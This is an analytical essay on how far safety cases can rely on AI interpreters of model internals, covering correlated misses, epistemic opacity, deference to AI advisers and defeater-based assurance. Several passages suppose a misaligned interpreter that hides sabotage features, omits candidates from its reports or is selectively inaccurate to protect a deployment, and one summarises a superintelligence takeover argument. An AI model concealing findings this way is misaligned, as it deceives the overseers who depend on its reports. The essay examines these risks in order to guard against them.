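Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing at all. Applied to interpreters, their argument starts with θ(x), the probability that an interpreter developed in a certain way misses item *x*. Suppose two such interpreters are so separate that, for any given item, a miss by one has no bearing on whether the other misses it. The probability that both miss item *x* is then θ(x)². Averaging over all items gives

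P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over items, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between items. The first term is what a developer gets by multiplying the two miss rates. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every item is equally difficult. Variation in difficulty is therefore enough to produce correlated failure. If the first interpreter misses a feature, that feature is probably hard, so the second is more likely than usual to miss it too.

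For example, suppose that interpreters miss 90% of concerning features only 1% of the time and the other 10% of features 41% of the time. The average miss rate is 5%:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05

Two interpreters both miss a feature with a probability of

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, or 1.69%

In the earlier example with 200 concerning features, the two interpreters would miss about 3.4 in common, compared with 0.5 if they failed independently. One interpreter alone would miss ten, so the second is still worth having. It catches about two-thirds of what the first misses, but a developer who assumed independence would expect it to catch 95%.

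Adding a third interpreter lowers the joint miss rate only to 0.69%, and it takes five to get below the 0.25% the developer expected from two. If all the interpreters use the same dictionary of features and a dangerous concept is missing from it, θ is 1 for that concept and no number of interpreters will find it.

These figures assume that people review a feature if any interpreter flags it. This rule increases false alarms. If each interpreter flags about 1,000 harmless features, two could flag up to 2,000, which adds roughly 80 hours of review. Requiring both interpreters to flag a feature would remove most false alarms but raise the miss rate to 8.3%, which is higher than with one interpreter.

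A majority vote is also risky. If each of three interpreters independently has a 60% chance of missing a certain feature, the majority misses it 65% of the time, because the interpreters that miss it usually outvote those that find it. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding versions always makes a voting system more reliable, and in this example it doesn't.

### Interpreters that find different things difficult

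Eckhardt and Lee's model treats both programs as products of the same kind of development. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to programs that people deliberately develop by different methods, for instance in different programming languages. If interpreters of types A and B have their own difficulty functions, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both types. It is negative if items that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two together do better than independent interpreters would.

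Suppose again that 10% of features are hard for each interpreter, and that it has a 41% chance of missing each of those and a 1% chance of missing each of the others. The chance that all the interpreters miss the same feature now depends on how many hard features they have in common.

| Overlap between the two sets of hard features | Both miss | Out of 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.69% | 3.4 |
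| Half | 0.89% | 1.8 |
| As much as chance would give | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| None | 0.09% | 0.2 |

A different interpreter can be useful even if it is much less accurate. Suppose the first interpreter is the one in the example, which misses 5% of concerning features, and the second misses 30%, whether they are hard or easy for the first. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, while two interpreters of the first type together miss about 1.7%. The different interpreter is the better addition as long as it misses less than about 34% of concerning features.

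Littlewood and colleagues don't think anyone can currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. But they expect different methods to produce at least somewhat different difficulties, which is enough to improve on Eckhardt and Lee's result if the methods are equally reliable. They also warn that a very different method may be so unreliable that the pair does worse.

Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, when a system needs only one working version, it is best to spread the versions evenly over the available methods. With five interpreters and three methods, a developer should split the interpreters two, two and one rather than three, one and one. No such simple result holds for a two-out-of-three vote, where using different methods can make the system less reliable.

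### Shared errors among language models

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood et al.) concludes that people have to measure how often versions of a program fail together. Researchers have begun to measure this for language models, mostly on exam questions and tasks where models judge text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. These figures suggest that models share misconceptions, but they don't measure how often two models are both wrong, so they can't provide the rate at which interpreters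 would all miss the same problem.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the agreement that two models would reach by chance. They build on a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if they were independent. A *k* of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. In the two-interpreter example, c_obs is 93.4% and c_exp is 90.5%, so *k* is 0.30. Most of the 93.4% agreement arises because both interpreters are usually right.

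Goel and colleagues used an extended version of this measure and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also had models judge whether others' answers were correct, and the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better when the same questions were multiple-choice. An interpreter that reviews another's labels might be too generous in the same way.

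The trend towards similar mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that more mistakes get through. Suppose better interpreters never miss the easy features in the example but still miss 41% of the hard ones. Error consistency rises from 0.30 to 0.38, while the joint miss rate stays almost the same, at 1.68%. The average miss rate falls to 4.1%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would think the pair had improved more than it had.

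Studies from 2026 express the problem as a number of effective votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. These equivalents describe how much a panel's average can be trusted, but the 51 items that all nine models got wrong are more relevant to a claim that something is absent.

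None of these studies tested AI interpreters on a model's internals. A feature's meaning is often less clear than the answer to an exam question, so interpreters may make more varied mistakes than the models in these studies did. But the interpreters may all rely on the same misleading examples of text. The correlation of 0.30 in the worked example is close to those researchers have measured among judges.

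### Choosing interpreters that differ

A developer can use several interpreters that differ in training data, method, access to the subject model and who built them. Each difference could remove some of the misses the interpreters share and leave others.

| What differs | Shared misses it could remove | Shared misses that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Features for a phrase that poisoned text taught one interpreter to consider harmless | Features that both misread because of text most developers use |
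| Developer | Features that one company's training makes its models overlook or hide | Features that are difficult for any current language model |
| Method | Features that look harmless in the text that activates them but have alarming effects when steered | Features missing from a dictionary that both methods use |
| Access | Features missing from one dictionary or one set of layers | Anything outside a shared definition of "concerning" |

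Using models from different developers may not, by itself, reduce shared errors much. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, typical pairs of models with different companies and architectures had a same-wrong-answer rate of about 40%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Sharing a company added about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about eight. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found some benefit from using different models. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate shared errors.

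Giving interpreters different methods and different access to the model seems more promising, because it can change which features are hard to find. For instance, one interpreter could label features from a sparse autoencoder while another answers questions about the raw activations. Aircraft designers similarly install instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even such differences do not guarantee that design faults will be independent, so developers still need evidence that the correlation between failures is low.

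An interpreter from another company may be less accurate. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, such a model described the subject model's features less well than a close relative of the subject model did. The break-even calculation suggests that a developer could accept a much less accurate outside interpreter if it really does miss different things.

Keeping teams apart can also have drawbacks. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Interpreter teams that never talk might all work from the same poor definition of deception. A developer could let them discuss the definition with the people who write the safety case but keep their labels and methods separate. It could also ask two groups to list concerning concepts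 independently.

### Measuring joint misses on planted flaws

To find out how often two interpreters fail together, a developer can give both the same planted flaws and record the result for each flaw. Separate miss rates are not enough. Suppose there are 300 different flaws, and the results are:

| | Second interpreter finds the flaw | Second interpreter misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First interpreter finds the flaw | 275 | 10 |
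| First interpreter misses it | 10 | 5 |

Each interpreter misses 15 of the 300 flaws, or 5%. If their misses were independent, fewer than one flaw on average would escape both, but five do. That is a joint miss rate of about 1.7%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. To support a claim with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than 0.25%, the rate expected under independence, the developer would need about 1,200 independent trials, with at least one interpreter finding the flaw in every trial.

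Multiplying the separate rates would avoid most of this work, but it assumes the independence that the developer needs to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. They also consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

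The choice of planted flaws affects the joint miss rate even more than the separate ones. Suppose that only 2% of the planted flaws are hard to find, compared with 10% of the real ones, and that the other figures are as before. The measured miss rate would be 1.8% for each interpreter and 0.35% for the two jointly. The real rates would be 5% and 1.69%, so the real joint rate would be almost five times the measured one. The developer should therefore include plenty of flaws that earlier interpreters missed, and report the results for easy and hard flaws separately.

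Developers can also make interpreters more alike by improving them on the same tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this problem for conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. If developers tune two interpreters on the same planted flaws, both may become good at finding those flaws and remain poor at finding others. Developers could reduce this risk by tuning each interpreter on different flaws and keeping a third set for testing them together.

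In the subject model itself, nobody knows how many concerning features there are. A developer might try to estimate the number from the overlap between the two interpreters, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the example with 200 concerning features, each interpreter finds 190, and about 183 of these are the same. The ecologists' formula gives

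190 × 190 / 183 ≈ 197

Together, the two interpreters have found about 197 different features, so the estimate suggests that almost none are missing, although both interpreters have missed the same three or four. The formula assumes that a feature found by one interpreter is no more likely than any other to be found by the second, which is false when some features are harder to find than others.

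## Relying on a conclusion that no human has worked through

People will check only part of the interpreters' work, however many interpreters a developer uses. Reviewers who accept a finding may therefore be accepting an inference that no person made, and perhaps one that no person could follow. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a conclusion from a computer can be justified, first about a mathematical proof and later about scientific simulations.

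### Epistemic opacity

The usual starting point is a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which Durán and Formanek quote in *Grounds for trust* (2018). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters for believing its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person ever to know all of those elements.

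In the earlier example, reading one million feature labels would take more than 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years. One reviewer couldn't read them all in a month, but a team of 40 could in a year, so people could check the labels even though nobody has. Nobody can currently check whether the interpreter used a sensible rule to produce each label, because developers can look up every number in its computation but can't say what rule the computation follows.

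Durán and Formanek add that people can fail to know a step in two ways. They may have no access to it, for instance because the computer discarded it, or they may have access but not enough time to check it. A full log of an interpreter's experiments gives reviewers access but may still be too long for them to check.

Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, blames opacity on poor software engineering, arguing that well-designed programs have separate modules in which people can find errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good design also deliberately hides details from programmers. Modular design is also hard to apply to an AI interpreter, because training, not a programmer, produces its inner workings. Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person examining the system. If so, more expert reviewers would not remove it.

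An opaque process can't be reason enough to reject a conclusion, or people could hardly rely on each other. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us, although we can track their inputs and outputs. A reviewer who trusts an experienced engineer's judgement is also trusting an opaque process. But people have long experience of how engineers go wrong and very little of how AI interpreters do.

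### The computer proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They listed a set of configurations and showed that any counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then verified that none of them could occur in a smallest counterexample, as *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) explains. The computer took over a month to check the 1,834 cases. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024), a person still cannot check any known proof without a computer.

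In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof needs the extra premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reasoning can't establish that premise, because it is a claim about a piece of equipment. He concluded that we know the theorem partly by experiment, much as we know a temperature from a thermometer.

Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. He thought Appel and Haken could treat their program as a mathematician treats her memory. If she remembers proving a minor result that morning, she can use it without first testing her memory, and her paper does not list the reliability of her memory among its premises. Burge thought the program did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster, so they could accept its output unless they had a reason to think something had gone wrong.

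Duede and Davey agree with Burge about the theorem but deny that his argument covers neural networks. Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case their program was checking and by what method. Burge contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she had always been right before, people would have good evidence for her next claim but not her reasons for it.

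Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has never been wrong about whether a graph can be coloured with four colours. If it classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable, mathematicians have strong evidence for the four colour theorem but no proof. But if it classifies one as not four-colourable, they can check that graph by hand. Similarly, people can check an AI's claim that a model contains something by examining what the AI found, but a claim that something is absent gives them only evidence.

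The disagreement between Tymoczko and Burge affects who has the burden of proof. If Burge's argument applied to AI interpreters, a reviewer could accept a finding until someone gave a reason to doubt it. It doesn't seem to apply, because nobody can state the method an interpreter uses to reach its labels. The developer therefore has to supply something like Tymoczko's premise, with evidence that this interpreter reliably gives true findings of this kind. Duede and Davey propose running a transparent proof-checker on the opaque system's output, which helps only when the output includes a proof.

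### Computational reliabilism

Safety engineers rarely have proofs, so strong evidence of reliability might be all they need. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which is more likely to make a good cup tomorrow than an unreliable machine that made one today by luck.

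Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. There are four sources of evidence that it is:

- Verification and validation: researchers make the same two kinds of check as under V&V 40.
- Robustness: they see whether different models agree. Two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5–10% more of the population affected.
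- Track record: they consider which methods have worked before and which have failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results to expect.

Durán and Formanek usually consider expert knowledge the weakest of these, but they give it more weight in climate science, where validation data are scarce.

Some evidence of each kind supports the reliability of an AI interpreter, though less than supports a good simulation. Tests on planted flaws, agreement between interpreters and past use all have the weaknesses described earlier, and experts have no theory that predicts how many deception features a model should contain. Computational reliabilism explains how a reviewer could be justified in accepting an opaque finding, but few of current interpreters' claims that something is absent would meet its standard.

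One objection is that the evidence of reliability may depend on other opaque processes. If a simulation uses random numbers, for example, its results are only as reliable as the program that generates those numbers. Goldman's theory avoids a regress because it does not require anyone to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient for science, so they ask for reasons to trust each source of evidence, but admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. For tests on model organisms, the chain can end fairly soon, because the researchers who planted a flaw can confirm its presence from the model's behaviour, without an interpreter.

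A highly accurate system may also be measuring the wrong thing. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on about 1,850 photographs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Durán argues that the researchers still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that were not part of the network's data. He therefore judges an algorithm's reliability not only by its technical performance but also by how well it fits established scientific knowledge and whether other researchers have tested and debated it. An interpreter's "deception" labels could similarly match a test set because both follow tone of voice. Steering experiments would help to expose that problem, unlike a higher score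 on the same test set.

### Choosing the cases over which to measure reliability

A process has no single reliability, because its share of true results depends on which cases people count. Suppose developers have checked 1,000 of an interpreter's findings, and the new finding is about deception late in a long conversation. They could estimate the interpreter's reliability from all 1,000 findings or only from those about deception.

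| Cases counted | Findings checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,000 | 95.7% |
| Findings about deception | 200 | 82.5% |
| Findings about deception late in long conversations | 50 | 60% |

The new finding belongs to all three groups, so the developer could truthfully quote any of these figures. The last group is most similar to the new finding but is small, so the true rate there could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. If the developer keeps narrowing the group, it will eventually contain only the new finding, which has no track record.

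Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for diagnosing and treating cancer. By his account, it was accurate in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. He defines reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, so someone must decide which range is appropriate. He also leaves open how to weigh different signs of reliability when they conflict.

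In a safety case, the context of use helps determine which group of cases to test, because it states which question the finding answers and for which model. Reviewers could also require the developer to choose the group before testing and to separate cases known to have different error rates. If long conversations make features harder to read, results from short ones should not count towards the error rate for long ones.

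A misaligned AI interpreter would be harder to deal with. It might be accurate about everything except findings that would stop a deployment that served its goals. Its record on other findings would then not show whether it could be trusted on these, and developers might have checked few findings of this kind.

### Using an opaque model to discover or to justify

Scientists often avoid the problem by using opaque models only for ideas. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives an example from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. By testing which measurements affected its predictions most, they narrowed the search to three. Mathematicians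 used these three to form a conjecture, and the work led to a theorem that they proved by ordinary means.

The proof does not mention the network, so it makes no difference that nobody understood how the network made its predictions. Duede thinks opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat a model's output as a finding in its own right. They then need reasons to believe it, and he argues that past accuracy usually doesn't meet the standards of a scientific discipline. Durán would reply that accuracy is only one of several signs of reliability, and that together these signs can be reason enough.

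A single search by an AI interpreter can involve both uses. In the example with one million features, when the interpreter flags a feature for people to examine, it is only suggesting where to look. But the developer also relies on its judgement that the unflagged features are harmless. The developer could therefore correctly say that people had confirmed every concerning feature in the report, even though the safety case depended mostly on judgements that nobody had confirmed.

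### Deferring to AI advisers

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, take reliance on AI much further. They describe four kinds of argument for safety: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge that it is safe. They intend the last, the deference argument, for a time when AI systems have become much more powerful. It runs roughly like this:

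1. The advisers are credible judges of whether a system is safe.
2. They judge that this system is safe to deploy.
3. The developer is therefore justified in deploying it, even if nobody can follow their reasoning.

An AI interpreter usually supplies one piece of evidence, and people decide what follows from it, whereas in a deference argument the AI supplies the conclusion. This difference is small if a developer deploys a model solely because an interpreter found no disposition to sabotage in it.

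There is a reasonable case for deferring to AI advisers, because if they were better judges than people, a developer who overruled them would make more mistakes. Patients defer to doctors for the same reason, often without understanding the diagnosis. But other doctors can follow the reasoning, and patients usually find out whether the treatment worked. AI advisers would be closer to Burge's genius, whose record is the only reason to believe her. They could build up a record on questions whose answers people later learn, such as whether a red team will break a safeguard. But developers can't safely wait to find out whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe. The first step therefore depends heavily on which cases the developer counts.

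### Recording what the decision-maker does not understand

People already defer to each other in safety decisions, often without writing down where they do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to make this deference visible. They worry that AI can now help produce a safety case that looks coherent but that nobody understands. Their method builds on a safety-case framework called Assurance 2.0. The person responsible for a decision writes a personal understanding statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than another.

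For each part of the safety case, the decision-maker claims either direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means being able to reconstruct, explain and defend that part. Warranted deference means knowing what role the part plays and having good grounds to trust the people who understand it. The decision-maker has to state those grounds.

The statement also includes a list of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well the person understands the item (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it does, the person has to learn more, justify deferring to someone, or not decide. Otherwise the gap is harmless and only needs to be recorded.

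Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of understanding, since people can easily overestimate their own. In one, the decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes, and passes if the colleague can then restate the hazards and controls correctly. In another, an expert describes previously undisclosed changes, such as an unvalidated model update, and the decision-maker predicts which claims they would weaken. At least five of six predictions must be correct or well reasoned. In a third, the decision-maker looks for errors planted in a plausible document.

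A team tried the method for 12 weeks on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The team first hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming, but that case assumed Google's own oversight and a far higher threshold for harm. They added controls, limited the agent to product code, and changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence.

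Four team members each wrote the statement for one of the four subjects. One recorded no understanding of where the case's one-in-10,000 risk target came from, although the decision depended on it. Another listed no gaps, which could mean there were none or that the writer hadn't noticed them. Barrett and colleagues report that writing the statements made people admit gaps even though they had helped build the safety case.

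The second trial used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barrett and colleagues sketched it as four subclaims: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. Much of the evidence consists of theories and analogies, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. The exercise still showed that the book's argument is by far thinnest where it claims that an international treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt one now.

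Nobody took the tests in either trial, so the trials show only that people can write these statements and find them useful. They do not show that the tests can distinguish real understanding from fluent talk, or that decisions improve. The plans also let the decision-maker or the project group mark some of the tests, which makes a generous result more likely.

Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of deference, in which a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. The engineers may in turn rely on an AI interpreter. One of the tests is what the decision-maker would do on learning that the technical team hadn't adequately understood a risk either. When an interpreter claims that something is absent, the team normally lacks that understanding.

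### A register for one finding

Suppose an interpreter has searched a coding agent and reports that it contains no undetected features for sabotage. The person who decides on deployment might write this register:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the interpreter's weights produce a label | Not at all | No, if its error rate is known for cases like this one | Record the gap |
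| How testers measured the miss rate on planted flaws | Its role only | Yes | Defer to an outside team that chose the flaws and ran the tests |
| Which concepts the dictionary of features lacks | Partially | Yes | Narrow the claim to concepts that the dictionary is known to contain |
| Whether real dispositions to sabotage resemble the planted ones | Not at all | Yes | Nobody to defer to, so do not decide on this basis |

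The first entry resembles one from RobotCorp, where a team member marked the internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 as a harmless gap because only its results mattered. But the gap here is harmless only if the condition in the third column holds, and the last entry casts doubt on that condition. Unless the register links the first and last entries, it will make the interpreter's opacity look less important than it is.

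The decision-maker could not settle the last entry by studying further, because nobody knows the answer. The developer could change the decision instead, as RobotCorp did. If the agent had access to only a few systems, and other evidence nearly justified that deployment without the interpreter, the answer in the third column could change to "no". The decision-maker could then reasonably go ahead without understanding the finding any better.

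## Listing and answering what could defeat the finding

A decision-maker's register shows which parts of a safety case one person does not understand, but a finding can also be wrong in ways nobody involved has noticed. To look for these errors, safety engineers list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. They try to answer each defeater and record any they cannot answer.

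### Kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. Suppose someone believes a wall is red because it looks red. If the painter says he painted it white, that is a reason to think the belief is false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If the person instead learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the distinction to safety cases and notes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, by questioning their own arguments as they write them.

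Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, add undermining defeaters, which give reasons to doubt the evidence itself. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a bat, the evidence is wrong. If Tweety is too young to fly, the evidence is right but the conclusion doesn't follow.

Undercutting defeaters are the easiest kind to overlook when an AI interpreter claims that something is absent, because its report would read the same whether the feature dictionary was complete or missing the relevant feature.

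### Confidence arguments for individual steps

Engineers have often mixed two questions in one document: why the system is safe, and why anyone should believe the evidence. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, report that this makes safety cases long and rambling, so that readers miss their weaknesses. They propose a safety argument that deals only with hazards and how the design controls them, and a separate confidence argument attached to it at particular points. There are three types of point, which in a safety case for a coding agent might look like this:

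- Inference: if the model has no features for sabotage, it will not sabotage the company.
- Context: the developer's list of concepts related to sabotage is the right one.
- Evidence: the interpreter's report is enough to show that the model has no such features.

For each step, the confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that the step is well supported, that the developer has identified the gaps in that support, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap is acceptable if there is probably no evidence against the step, or if the gap hardly affects the rest of the safety case.

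Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump whose safety case relies on a design document, which the word processor might have corrupted. They answer that nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document. The second answer rarely applies to an AI interpreter, because later tests may not reveal a feature it missed.

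### Eliminative argumentation

Francis Bacon suggested in 1620 establishing a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues apply this idea to safety. They argue that a passed test supports a claim only once someone has said which doubt it removes.

They work through the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Like an interpreter's report, the evidence consists of people looking for something and not finding it. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no mistakes by users. There are six doubts about this:

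- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review may have been poor.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been untypical.
- They may have used the device in untypical conditions.

In the example, the developer removes the first four doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six". It is not a fraction and doesn't mean the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. They care less about the total than about the two doubts that remain, because knowing them lets a developer decide whether they are worth more work.

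People can always think of another doubt, so the developer has to stop somewhere. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim seems so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. For the keypad, a review that followed accepted practice was enough. Interpretability has few accepted practices, so a developer would have to go further before stopping.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter method, which involves looking at a safety case in several ways. The positive view is a check that each step follows from the claims and evidence below it. The negative view is a deliberate search for defeaters. The third view covers residual doubts, which the developer cannot remove but accepts, with reasons. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby also assess probabilities, which are a separate problem.

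The aim is a safety case so well supported that no credible new information would change the verdict. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) classify each claim in a case as true, false or unsupported. A defeater is a doubt about a claim, and it makes the claim unsupported until somebody shows that the doubt is mistaken or accepts it as a residual risk. Every claim that depends on the doubted claim also becomes unsupported, up to the claim that the system is safe.

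For example, an electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. A colleague objects that any of them could soon fail. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but has no such evidence about the switch or wiring. Nobody has found anything wrong with the light, but the claim that it is OK is unsupported until the electrician extends the argument to cover future failures.

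A successful defeater usually leaves a claim unsupported rather than proving it false. For example, showing that an interpreter's search was poor doesn't show that the model has a feature for sabotage. The exception is an exact defeater, which states the opposite of the claim. A developer could start from "the model has a feature for sabotage" and try to refute it. The feature might be in the dictionary under a harmless label, missing from the dictionary, or spread over several entries. The developer would have to rule out all three and have a reason to think there are no other possibilities.

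*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 and treats a safety case as incomplete until the developer has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also recommends ranking defeaters and investigating the most significant first, since new threats may emerge after release.

### Ten defeaters for one step

Suppose a developer argues that a model has no feature for sabotage because the interpreter found none, and a second interpreter agrees. The table lists ten defeaters for this argument, with a judgement of whether a careful developer could remove each one today.

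| Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would answer it | Likely status today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team has already found such a feature in this model | Rebutting | Results from everyone who has studied the model | Removable |
| The developer narrowed the definition of "sabotage" during the search | Undercutting | A definition that outsiders approved beforehand | Removable |
| The interpreter examined an earlier version of the model | Undermining | A record of the exact version, and a new search after any further training | Removable |
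| The interpreter found candidates but left them out of its report | Undermining | A full log, made by software that the interpreter cannot edit | Removable |
| The interpreter did well in tests by recalling published answers | Undermining | Tests on new, unpublished cases | Removable |
| The dictionary lacks the feature | Undercutting | Proof that the dictionary covers everything relevant to sabotage | Open: dictionaries miss features even in artificial data |
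| The disposition is spread over many features that each look harmless | Undercutting | Success on model organisms whose flaws are spread out in this way | Open: natural flaws may be more spread out than planted ones |
| The interpreter gave the feature a harmless label by mistake | Undercutting | A low miss rate on flaws like the real ones | Open: measured miss rates are high |
| Both interpreters have the same blind spot | Undercutting | A low joint miss rate on hard cases | Open: there is little evidence from work on model internals |
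| The interpreter hid the feature on purpose | Undermining | Frequent checks that it cannot recognise, or proof that it is too weak to deceive | Open: nobody can yet rule this out |

The confidence argument for this step would therefore have three parts. First, the developer would cite tests in which the interpreter found planted flaws. Second, it would list the ten defeaters as gaps, ideally with additions from outside reviewers. Third, it would have to argue that the five that remain unanswered are acceptable, which is plausible only if the rest of the safety case hardly depends on the finding.

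Most of the removable defeaters concern whether the evidence is sound, while most of the open ones concern whether it shows what the developer needs. Hawkins and colleagues observe that soundness is generally easier to argue, and suggest arguing the two separately so that developers pay attention to both. They also advise checking whether several lines of argument share a gap. Here, a red team that used the interpreter's report to decide where to look would not provide independent support.

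### What the count conceals

In the notation of Goodenough and colleagues, this developer could reach 5|10. The figure conceals a good deal.

First, it gives every defeater the same weight. Removing the doubt about the model's version takes a few hours of record-keeping, but removing the doubt about the dictionary might take years of research. Any one of the five open defeaters could hide a dangerous feature, so removing the other five does not compensate for them.

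The count also depends on how finely the developer divides the doubts. For example, the developer might answer the defeater about harmless labels with tests on planted flaws, which raises three narrower doubts: there were too few flaws, the developer had tuned the interpreter on the same ones, or they were unlike real ones. Goodenough and colleagues count the narrower doubts in place of the original, so the total becomes 12. With enough work the developer could remove the first two but probably not the third, which would raise the count from 5|10 to 7|12. That looks better, but five doubts would still be open, and any of them could defeat the claim.

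Finally, the count leaves out doubts that nobody raised. A careless developer who thought of only the five removable defeaters would report 5|5, which means total confidence. A reviewer who compared only the counts would prefer this case to a more careful developer's.

Assurance 2.0 avoids some of this because one open defeater is enough to leave the claim unsupported. But the developer can still close the case by accepting all five open defeaters as residual doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues require the developer to justify this by considering how likely each problem is and how much harm it could do. Nobody knows the likelihood for the missing feature, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a short justification. Reading the list of accepted doubts before the main argument would be sensible.

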